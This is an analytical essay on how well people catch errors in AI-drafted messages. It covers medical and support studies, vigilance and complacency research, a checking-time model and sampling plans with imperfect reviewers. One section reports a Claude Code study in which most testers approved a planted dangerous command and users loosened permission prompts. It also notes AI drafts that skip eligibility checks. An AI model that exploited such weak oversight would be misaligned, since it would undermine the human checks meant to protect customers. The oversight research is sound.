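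Radiology offers stronger evidence that experience helps, though it concerns images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced readers were more than twice as likely to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated more than half of those images incorrectly. Reading a mammogram depends on trained judgement, with few hard facts to check, so these percentages should not be applied to refund emails. They do suggest that it is risky to give the review of AI drafts to the newest staff because it looks like simple work.

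### Which errors get through

Biro's results give little support to the idea that reviewers miss what is absent from a draft far more often than what is wrong on the page. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelt drug name, which was visible in the draft, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis, which they could find only by thinking about the patient's message afresh. But this compares only one error of each sort, so chance could easily hide a real difference.

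Omissions are common. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which 18% of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes left something out and 11.5% included something invented. About one note in 20 had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. The median clinician's edit changed 9% of a note's text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of their patients' charts. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing information than invented facts. Reviewers can evidently notice some omissions, at least when they have reason to know what should be there.

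Knowing what the AI usually leaves out helps reviewers. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, AI scribes most often left out the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had described. A support team could draw up a similar list from its own faulty replies. It might find, for example, that the AI often confirms a refund without mentioning that the customer has to return the item first.

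Some apparent omissions are differences of opinion about what is worth saying. The emergency department's audit found six omissions in the AI drafts. The researchers also found that 21 of 36 notes the same six physicians had written by hand left out the same item. Counting all of these omissions as errors would make the physicians look careless for following their normal practice.

AI checkers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Some of the 93 may also have been deletions, but automated checks may be weakest on errors that people also find hard to catch.

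A false detail that fits its surroundings is also hard to catch, because the wording looks normal. In the study of chart summaries, the AI wrote that a patient had "severe" narrowing of a heart valve when the record said "moderate". Either word would fit the sentence, so a reviewer has to check the record to find the error. Some of the scribes in Fox's audit recorded what patients said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination. A careful reader could detect that error by reasoning that nobody can physically examine a patient over the telephone.

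*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on recordings of electrical brain activity in 27 people as they read AI-generated text, some of it false. Their brains responded differently to false words than to true ones only when they recognised the words as false. When they missed a plausible falsehood, the recordings showed no sign that the brain had registered a conflict. The study is small, and electrodes on the scalp may miss a faint signal. But if the finding holds, reviewers can't rely on a feeling that something is off. They need to decide in advance which details to look up, and look them up even when the sentence seems fine.

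Some errors are impossible to find by reading the draft, however closely. To catch the outdated vaccination advice in Biro's study, the doctor had to know that the guidance had changed. Reviewers also couldn't tell from the draft that eligibility checks had been skipped in Mohammadi's simulated support desk. When reviewers miss errors like these, the result reflects the information the company gave them as much as how well they read.

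How hard a fact is to look up also affects how often people check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no AI advice. A support agent who has to open three systems to confirm a delivery date will probably check it less often than one who sees the date beside the draft.

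Reviewers can still miss errors when they have the relevant facts. The consultants had the decisive interview notes in their files throughout, but they also had a fluent analysis from GPT-4 that pointed to another brand, and more than a third of those who used it made the wrong recommendation.

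## Whether reviewers catch fewer errors over time

The doctors in Biro's simulation answered 18 messages each. A support agent who approves drafts full-time may read that many before her first break, every working day for years. If reviewers become less careful over time, a catch rate measured in one sitting is a poor guide to how many errors she will catch.

There are three reasons to expect reviewers to catch fewer errors over time. The vigilance decrement sets in within a session, complacency develops over weeks of good drafts, and the prevalence effect emerges as models improve and errors become rare. None of the experiments that first established these effects involved reading text.

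### Within a session

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens the longer they watched, even though they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved the same distance every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes.

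Mackworth found that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research survey written for a book on tank crews. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with the decline usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%. Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

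Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, distinguishes between how well a person can tell a signal from the background and how sure she wants to be before she reports one. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers wanted more certainty over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that observers became worse at telling signals from the background. Other researchers suggested that same year that observers might stop looking for part of the time.

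These explanations have different consequences for a company that reviews drafts. Take again the reviewer who stops 70% of faulty drafts and 98 of 9,800 sound ones, and suppose her catch rate drops to 50% by the afternoon. The theory measures her ability to tell the two apart as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the morning this is 0.52 + 2.33 = 2.85. The number of sound drafts she would now stop depends on the cause:

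| What has changed | Catch rate | Sound drafts stopped, of 9,800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet (morning) | 70% | 98 |
| She wants to be surer before she stops a draft (d′ still 2.85) | 50% | 21 |
| She is worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones (d′ now 2.33) | 50% | 98 |
| She approves two drafts in seven without reading them | 50% | 70 |

A company cannot distinguish these cases by counting only the faults its reviewers find. Also counting the sound drafts they stop gives it at least some evidence.

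The clock experiments may apply only weakly to reviewing drafts. The skipped step was over in a moment, so an observer who looked away could not go back to it, whereas a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about radiologists and airport screeners. Results for harder tasks are also inconsistent. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used up to 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. One could not predict from this literature alone whether a reviewer of refund letters gets worse over a morning.

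### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

An August 2026 study of software work is closer to the reviewer's job. Claude Code is an AI system from Anthropic that writes and runs code. In its original default mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses, much as a support agent does with a draft. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

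Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

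Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session.

Most testers were not reading carefully enough to begin with, so the steep fall from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early group, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it.

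Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between testers who met it early and others who met it late, and it also does not show that individual testers got worse. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may include more of them. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap.

The published counts also suggest that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers seem to have done worse on the commands that the check also missed, so a person who reads only what an automated check has passed may catch even less than their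 overall rate suggests.

### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are routine and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal. The same population of users rejects 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a piece of work, which is more telling.

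Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind or matters of taste but, like the clinic pilots, they show that users don't approve everything. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users usually have their own idea of what they want. Approving a template before its first use is more like judging a plan than answering a permission prompt, while the opposite is true of approving the two-hundredth delivery update of the day. If the comparison holds, it favours first-use approval, though nobody has tested it on customer messages.

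Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, another AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap.

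The whole study warrants caution. The danger in a shell command is in technical text and may not be obvious to a tired reader, while a wrong refund is in plain English. But someone reviewing a refund usually has to look something up, and the testers did not. The testers also had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and they might have refused more often on a system they had to maintain. The company had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in the announcement that made the automated check its product's default. The results do not include false alarms by either the testers or the software.

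The sample of 1,053 people is large, and most of these objections can't fully explain the gap between 14% and 89%. The study is strong evidence that frequent approval requests can turn into a formality, but much weaker evidence about how quickly that happens.

### After a run of good work

A reviewer who sees good AI drafts for weeks might reasonably begin to trust the AI, and then fail to notice its errors. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this kind of decline. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the system failed to correct one, and the participant had to step in.

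The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with changing reliability. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the system was.

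The second result matters as much as the first for a company deciding how to organise its reviewers. An agent who approves drafts between phone calls resembles the participants who were also flying the plane. A full-time reviewer resembles those who only watched the gauges, though she may be more likely to get bored.

Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a repeat of the experiment with 24 people and an eye-tracking camera. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten minutes. The automation corrected 14 of these malfunctions at the high setting and nine at the low setting, and left the rest for the participant. People with steadily reliable automation detected a smaller share of the failures than any other group and looked at the gauges less often.

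Both experiments lasted two hours in all, so applying their results to weeks of reviewing is an extrapolation. No study seems to have followed reviewers of AI-written customer messages for months and measured how many errors they missed. Some of the clinic pilots ran long enough to do this. New York's covered more than ten months, but it recorded how many drafts staff used and how long staff took, which can't show whether they missed more errors later in the pilot.

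Claude Code's settings show indirectly what people do over a longer period. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Some of the growth may come from new users who copied a colleague's settings, so it does not prove that individuals grew careless. But people who tire of a check may remove it instead of doing it badly. A support team might do the same with a button that approves everything in the queue.

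A slow decline in reviewers' checking may also reinforce itself. A reviewer who checks less finds fewer errors, and if she judges the AI by the errors she finds, it will seem to have improved, which gives her a reason to check even less. Customer complaints will only partly correct her impression, because customers miss many errors too.

### When errors become rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 by having people look for target objects in artificial baggage images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn.

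The clearest test with professionals used the same cases twice. HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers examine mammograms among their normal clinical cases, where cancer is rare, and again in a set where cancer was common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the other set, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

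The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter as well as the rarity of targets overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players had a 92% detection rate for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects delivery dates may therefore stay alert to them but overlook the one message in 10,000 that contains another customer's address. The sampling schemes are also poor at catching this kind of error.

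Later work suggests that some of the prevalence effect comes from haste or distraction. People who rarely see a target can get into the habit of answering "nothing there" before they have finished looking, and in one version of the task they caught their mistakes when they could take back their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 members of the public searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. If that is right, the prevalence effect overlaps with the third explanation of the vigilance decrement, and the division between them partly reflects how researchers set up their experiments.

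All of this evidence concerns images. A draft message stays in view like a mammogram, but a reviewer who compares every refund with the payment log does not have to spot anything, so the rarity of errors should hardly affect her. The risk is that she stops opening the log after hundreds of amounts have matched.

Better AI can leave customers better off even if reviewers miss a larger share of its faults. If the fault rate falls from 50% to 1%, there are 50 times fewer faults. Even if reviewers then miss four times as large a share of them, the number that reach customers falls by a factor of 12.5. A falling catch rate may therefore not be a problem in itself.

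### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers had been too quick to call people complacent. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. Moray therefore held that to prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

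Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for the flight simulation. They measured how performance on each task suffered when people looked at it less often, then calculated which division of attention reduced overall performance least. By this calculation, people should have looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds, and these intervals were almost the same whether or not the automation was reliable. The group with steadily reliable automation was furthest from this ideal. But all the groups tended to move towards it over the two hours, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. If steadily reliable automation had gradually made people complacent, the group that used it should have moved away from the ideal.

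The ideal, however, depends on how one weighs missed failures. The calculation treats missing all the automation failures as equally bad whether there are two in ten minutes or seven, so each miss counts for more when failures are rare. This is largely why reliability doesn't affect the result. If each missed failure did the same amount of harm, as a wrong refund roughly does, fewer failures would justify fewer looks.

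Moray's point partly applies to all three time scales. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers in clock-like tasks may become more reluctant to report signals because they have learned how rare signals are. By their fiftieth harmless prompt, Anthropic's testers had also learned something about how rare dangerous prompts were, but not very much, because 50 harmless prompts in a row are consistent with up to about 6% being dangerous. Learning does not excuse a reviewer who misses more errors at the end of every afternoon, because drafts at five o'clock are as likely to be faulty as drafts at nine.

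### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo has worked out a standard of the kind Moray asked for, and applied it to people who check AI drafts. The model weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes that an error costs later. It uses these quantities:

- q is the share of drafts that are faulty.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking a draft.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
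- R is the time it takes to repair an error once she has found it.
- c is the time it costs someone, often someone else, to deal with an error that she missed. It is larger than R.

The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the remainder in the next five, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. At that point

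q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) ÷ κ = 1

The left-hand side is the chance that the next minute reveals an error, multiplied by the time saved by catching it. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† ("q dagger") is the fault rate at or below which the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours to put right an error that got out. Then q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best policy at different fault rates is as follows:

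| Fault rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that customers receive the same number of errors as the AI improves from 20% faulty drafts to 1%, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to spend less time checking. Fewer errors reach customers only when the fault rate falls below 0.85% and she stops checking.

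The catch rate falls from 96% to 15%, even though this reviewer never gets tired, never trusts the AI more than it deserves and always makes the best decision. A low or falling catch rate therefore does not by itself prove complacency. One would also have to know how common errors were, how long they took to find and how much harm they did.

The seriousness of an error can matter more than the fault rate in deciding how long to review each draft. Suppose an error in an email takes one minute to find and two to repair, and 2% of drafts are faulty. If a mistake about a parcel takes half an hour to sort out, q†, the fault rate below which drafts aren't worth reading, is 1/28, or 3.6%, so the reviewer shouldn't read them at all. If a wrong dose counts as 100 hours, a crude measure of harm to a patient, q† is about 0.017%. The reviewer should then spend nearly five minutes on every draft, and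 would catch about 99% of the faults.

Real reviewing is messier than the model, which assumes at most one important error per draft and a steady chance of finding it that does not decline with tiredness. If fatigue doubled κ in Lijo's example, q† would double too, and twice as many errors would escape at the higher fault rates even under the best policy. The exact formula also fails when errors are discovered in a different pattern. For instance, if the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, the escape rate is no longer constant, and falls from 0.84% at a fault rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. But whatever the pattern of discovery, a reviewer who believes that errors are rarer will spend the same time checking or less.

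### When less checking becomes over-trust

In this model, a reviewer who over-trusts the AI checks drafts as if fewer were faulty than really are. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are. She spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of all messages go out with an error instead of 0.85%. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, including the repairs she no longer makes. But the extra errors take about 46 minutes a draft to clear up later, so the company and its customers lose about 34 minutes a draft overall. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI reviewer behaved in much the same way when its instructions understated the error rate.

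Lijo gives the loss for a reviewer who believes the fault rate to be m times lower than it is, as long as she still does some checking:

loss = κ(m − 1 − ln m)

A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are (m = 10) loses 34 minutes. One who thinks they are ten times more common than they are (m = 0.1) loses only seven, on unnecessary checking. A company that is unsure how good its drafts are therefore loses less time by overestimating the error rate than by underestimating it.

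Reviewers can sensibly check less when someone has recently measured the fault rate on this kind of message and mistakes are easy to correct. They are over-trusting the drafts if they rely instead on how fluent the drafts are, the supplier's figures or a fortnight without complaints. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, a company needs 352 drafts in a row that someone has checked fully and found sound. Drafts that a reviewer approved without reading properly do not count.

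The person who decides how long to check may also not be the person who suffers from the errors. A wrong refund might take up two hours of the customer's and the shop's time combined. The agent who approved it may never hear of it, but her manager may see every day how many drafts she cleared. For her, c is close to zero, and checking less saves her time. Approving everything would be rational for her, and calling her complacent would blame her for how the company set up her job, which is what Moray and Inagaki warned about.

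A sensible decision to stop checking can also become over-trust if the fault rate later rises, even if the reviewer does nothing differently. Suppose a careful audit finds a fault rate of 0.5% and, given the figures in Lijo's example, the team rightly stops checking. A month later, the supplier updates the model and the rate rises to 5%. The team now loses about 16 minutes per draft compared with the best policy, and because nobody is reading the drafts, it may not learn of the problem until an angry customer complains.

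## What each review scheme lets through when reviewers miss errors

In the sampling arithmetic so far, the reviewer spotted every fault in the messages she read. Suppose instead that she catches 35% of them, close to the rate for doctors in Biro's simulation. The shop still sends 10,000 messages a month, 200 of them faulty. The figures that follow illustrate how each scheme behaves and do not predict any real company's results.

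Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, point out that standard factory sampling plans assume perfect inspection, and that even modest error rates can make a plan accept bad batches more often than its designers intended.

### Approving every message

With per-message approval, the calculation is short:

faulty drafts stopped = 200 × 35% = 70

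faulty drafts sent = 200 − 70 = 130

escape rate = 130 ÷ 10,000 = 1.3%

At half a minute per draft, the reading takes 83 hours, or about 70 minutes for each fault stopped. The shop already reads every draft, so it can stop more faults only by raising the catch rate or paying for a second reader. If the two readers' misses were independent, about 85 faulty messages would escape (200 × 0.65²), and the second reading would take another 83 hours.

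The second reading may help less than that. *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors* (Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, 2025) quotes the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who thought double inspection as usually practised was less reliable than single inspection because each inspector relies on the other: "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible." The paper favours inspectors who work without seeing one another's verdicts.

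Per-message approval does much better against an error that repeats. If the refund template has the wrong deadline, a reviewer with a 35% chance of noticing it in each draft needs about three drafts on average (1 ÷ 0.35). About two wrong letters go out before the reviewer notices and someone can correct the template.

An automated check changes how much a reviewer reads more than how many faulty drafts she stops. At the strict setting in the earlier example, the check flagged 160 of the 200 faulty drafts and 490 sound ones. If she reads only those 650 drafts and still catches 35% of the faulty ones, she stops 56, compared with 70 if she reads all 10,000. She would probably catch more than 35%, since a quarter of the flagged drafts are faulty and the flag gives her a reason to look. At 70% she would stop 112. These figures assume that the errors she can spot are spread evenly between flagged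 and unflagged drafts, and the Claude Code experiment suggests they may not be.

### Approving a template once

With first-use approval, a faulty template reaches either all of its intended recipients or none. Suppose the refund template produces 1,000 letters a month and gives the wrong deadline, which the approver has a 35% chance of noticing. In the other 65% of cases, all 1,000 letters are wrong every month until somebody else notices. The average for the first month is 650 wrong letters, but the actual number would be either 0 or 1,000.

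For errors that arise later, such as an outdated deadline or an invented delivery date, the approver's catch rate is zero.

Templates are cheap enough to show to several people. With three approvers who miss errors independently, and a rule that one objection is enough to stop the template, the chance that it passes falls to 0.65³, or 27%. A majority vote would be a mistake here. The chance that at least two of the three object is

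3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ ≈ 28%

which is worse than having a single approver. Maisano and colleagues recommend majority voting, and for their example it works well, because at the moderate error rates they consider, each of their five imaginary inspectors misses fewer than half of the defects. When each person is more likely than not to miss the error, the majority is usually wrong.

### Sampling 50 messages a week

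Now suppose a reviewer reads 50 sent messages a week, chosen at random, which takes her 25 minutes. If an error appears in every message, she finds it after about three looks on average, so almost certainly in the first week. If it appears in 0.1% of messages, she has a much longer wait:

messages read before the first catch = 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.35) ≈ 2,857

weeks = 2,857 ÷ 50 ≈ 57

A perfect reviewer would take 20 weeks.

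A common error and a rare one affect the same number of customers, on average, by the time she first catches them. The shop sends about 2,300 messages a week, and she reads one in 46. She notices the error in about a third of the faulty ones she reads, so an average of about 132 customers receive an error by the time she first catches it. A common error reaches that many customers within a day, while a rare one takes more than a year.

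Detecting a given fault rate also takes more reading. The chance that she records at least one fault in n messages is now

1 − (1 − 0.35p)^n

To have a 95% chance of recording at least one fault when 1% of messages are faulty, she has to read 855 messages instead of 299, which takes about seven hours instead of two and a half. The upper limit given by the rule of three rises in the same proportion. After 300 messages with no recorded fault, the shop can be confident only that the fault rate is below about 2.9%, not 1%.

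Reading a few messages from each template is still a good idea, but errors take longer to find when reviewers miss some of them. A perfect reviewer who reads two messages a month from every template finds every repeated error in the fixed wording within a month. A reviewer with a 35% chance of catching an error each time she reads it finds 58% of them in the first month, 82% within two months and 92% within three.

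Auditors treat this problem as part of "nonsampling risk", which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that sets the rules for auditing US listed companies, separates from the risk that a sample is unrepresentative. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document she has examined can make a procedure ineffective even if she examines every item. The standard also says that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be true for a trained auditor with the invoice in front of her, but the risk is far from negligible when reviewers catch only 35% of errors.

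Still, sampling has one advantage over per-message approval when a reviewer misses many errors, because the shop can compensate by having the reviewer read more messages. A sample of 100 messages at a 35% catch rate turns up as many errors, on average, as a sample of 50 at 70%.

### Dodge's plan with an imperfect reviewer

Dodge's plan, CSP-1, has a reviewer check every draft until she finds 100 sound ones in a row, then read one in 20 until she finds a fault. A reviewer who misses a fault counts the draft as sound, so missed errors look like clean runs and the plan relaxes too early. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's formula for the share of items inspected:

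F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The p in this formula is the rate at which the inspector finds faults, which for a perfect inspector is the true fault rate. Here it has to be the recorded rate, 35% × 2% = 0.7%. With f = 5% and i = 100:

chance that 100 drafts in a row look sound = 0.993^100 ≈ 50% (13% for a perfect reviewer)

share read = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.495) ≈ 9.6%

escape rate = 2% × (1 − 0.35 × 0.096) ≈ 1.93%

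In a month, the reviewer reads about 960 drafts and stops seven of the month's 200 faulty drafts. A perfect reviewer would have read 2,800 and stopped 57. If she had also read 2,800, she would have stopped 20, so most of the loss comes from faults she reads and misses, and the rest from drafts the plan no longer requires her to read.

With a 35% catch rate, the plan also loses its 1.5% ceiling on the long-run escape rate.

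| True fault rate | Escape rate, perfect reviewer | Share read at 35% | Escape rate at 35% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.46% | 6% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 0.87% | 7% | 0.98% |
| 2% | 1.43% | 10% | 1.93% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 24% | 4.6% |
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 65% | 7.7% |

When drafts are good, the reviewer's misses barely matter because the plan stops few faults anyway. They matter most at the bottom of the table, where a perfect reviewer would read nearly every draft and stop every fault in the ones she read. Even when the imperfect reviewer returns to full checking, she misses 65% of the faults.

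More customers also receive a new error before anyone notices it. If a reviewer reads one draft in 20 and catches every error in the drafts she reads, an average of 19 faulty drafts go out before she catches one. If she catches only 35% of those errors, the average rises to 56.

Other sampling plans behave similarly. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) modelled a factory that accepts or rejects batches of 4,000 items after checking 150 of them. It compared a perfect inspector with ones who missed 15% of defects, wrongly rejected 1% of good items, or did both. Missed defects raised the share of defective items leaving the factory at every level of incoming quality and also reduced inspection. False alarms lowered that share by triggering more inspection.

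False alarms would have the same effect on Dodge's plan. If the reviewer also stops 1% of sound drafts, as in the first example, she reads 22% of drafts instead of 10%. But the escape rate falls only from 1.93% to 1.84%, because she still misses most of the faults in the extra drafts.

### What a falling error rate means

In this example the true fault rate is 2%, but the reviewer's records show 0.7%. A manager who sees only the records would think the drafts had about a third as many faults as they do. Suppose the recorded rate has halved six months later.

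| | At first | Better drafts | Worse reviewing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True fault rate | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Recorded fault rate | 0.7% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Escape rate, per-message approval | 1.3% | 0.65% | 1.65% |

The manager gets the same report in the last two columns, although half as many customers receive errors in one case and a quarter more do in the other. The two cases also look the same under Dodge's plan, which would reduce the share of messages read from 10% to 7% in both.

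Small samples also make the results vary by chance. A reviewer who reads 50 messages a week and records an average of 0.7% as faulty will record no faults in about one month in five.

False alarms can hide the problem altogether. Maisano and colleagues give the general formula for what an inspector records, here with c for the catch rate and a for the false-alarm rate:

recorded rate = c × p + a × (1 − p)

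If 2% of drafts are faulty (p), and reviewers catch 35% of those (c) but also wrongly flag 1% of sound drafts (a), the recorded error rate is 1.68%. This is close to the true 2% only by coincidence, since 98 of every 168 drafts that reviewers record as faulty have nothing wrong with them.

A company that knows both rates can work backwards:

p = (recorded rate − a) ÷ (c − a)

The accuracy of the estimated fault rate depends on the accuracy of the estimated catch rate. Biro's data were consistent with catch rates from 24% to 44%. If false alarms have been removed, a recorded fault rate of 0.7% could therefore mean a true rate from 1.6% to 2.9%, before allowing for chance in the sample. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring inspectors' errors in designed experiments and building the results into the plan. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) made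 a similar case three decades earlier, arguing that a factory should measure the inspector's influence on the results even if it does not understand how that influence works.

### Better and worse reviewers

The 35% figure is a rough estimate from one small experiment on doctors, so the rows below show how much the results depend on it. Every row uses a 2% fault rate unless another is given.

| Catch rate | 20% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
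|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty messages that escape per-message approval, of 200 | 160 | 130 | 60 | 20 |
| Chance that one approver passes a faulty template | 80% | 65% | 30% | 10% |
| Messages to read for a 95% chance of recording a 1% fault rate | 1,497 | 855 | 427 | 332 |
| Weeks to find an error in 0.1% of messages, reading 50 a week | 100 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| Escape rate under Dodge's plan | 1.97% | 1.93% | 1.75% | 1.56% |

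Per-message approval gains the most from better reviewers. If reviewers catch 90% of errors instead of 35%, the number that escape approval falls from 130 to 20. Dodge's plan hardly improves, because at this error rate most faulty drafts are sent unread. A company with excellent reviewers therefore has a much stronger case for having them approve every message than a company with tired reviewers, which would spend 83 hours a month to stop a third of the errors or fewer.

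### When a reviewer misses the same error every time

All of these figures depend on the assumption that each reading is an independent chance to spot the error. This hardly matters for errors that occur in only one message, since a reviewer reads each faulty draft once, but it matters a great deal when she sees the same wrong deadline 50 times. If she doesn't know that the return period has changed, she will approve all 50 letters for the same reason.

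Engineers who inspect metal for cracks face the same problem. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied repeated inspections with electrical probes and warned that one inspector's repeat checks may not be independent, because earlier results can influence later ones. Changing the inspector does not fully solve this, because, as Maisano and colleagues acknowledge, several people may all tend to misjudge the same kind of flaw even if they never speak to one another.

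One way to put numbers on this comes from nuclear power. A method called THERP, which analysts use to estimate operators' errors, raises the chance of failing a task when the operator has just failed the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its five equations into one:

chance of a second failure = d + (1 − d) × k

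Here k is the chance of failing the second task on its own and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With k = 65%, two readings of the same faulty template would go as follows:

| Dependence | d | Second reading also misses | Both readings miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 65% | 42% |
| Low | 5% | 67% | 43% |
| Moderate | 14% | 70% | 46% |
| High | 50% | 83% | 54% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 65% |

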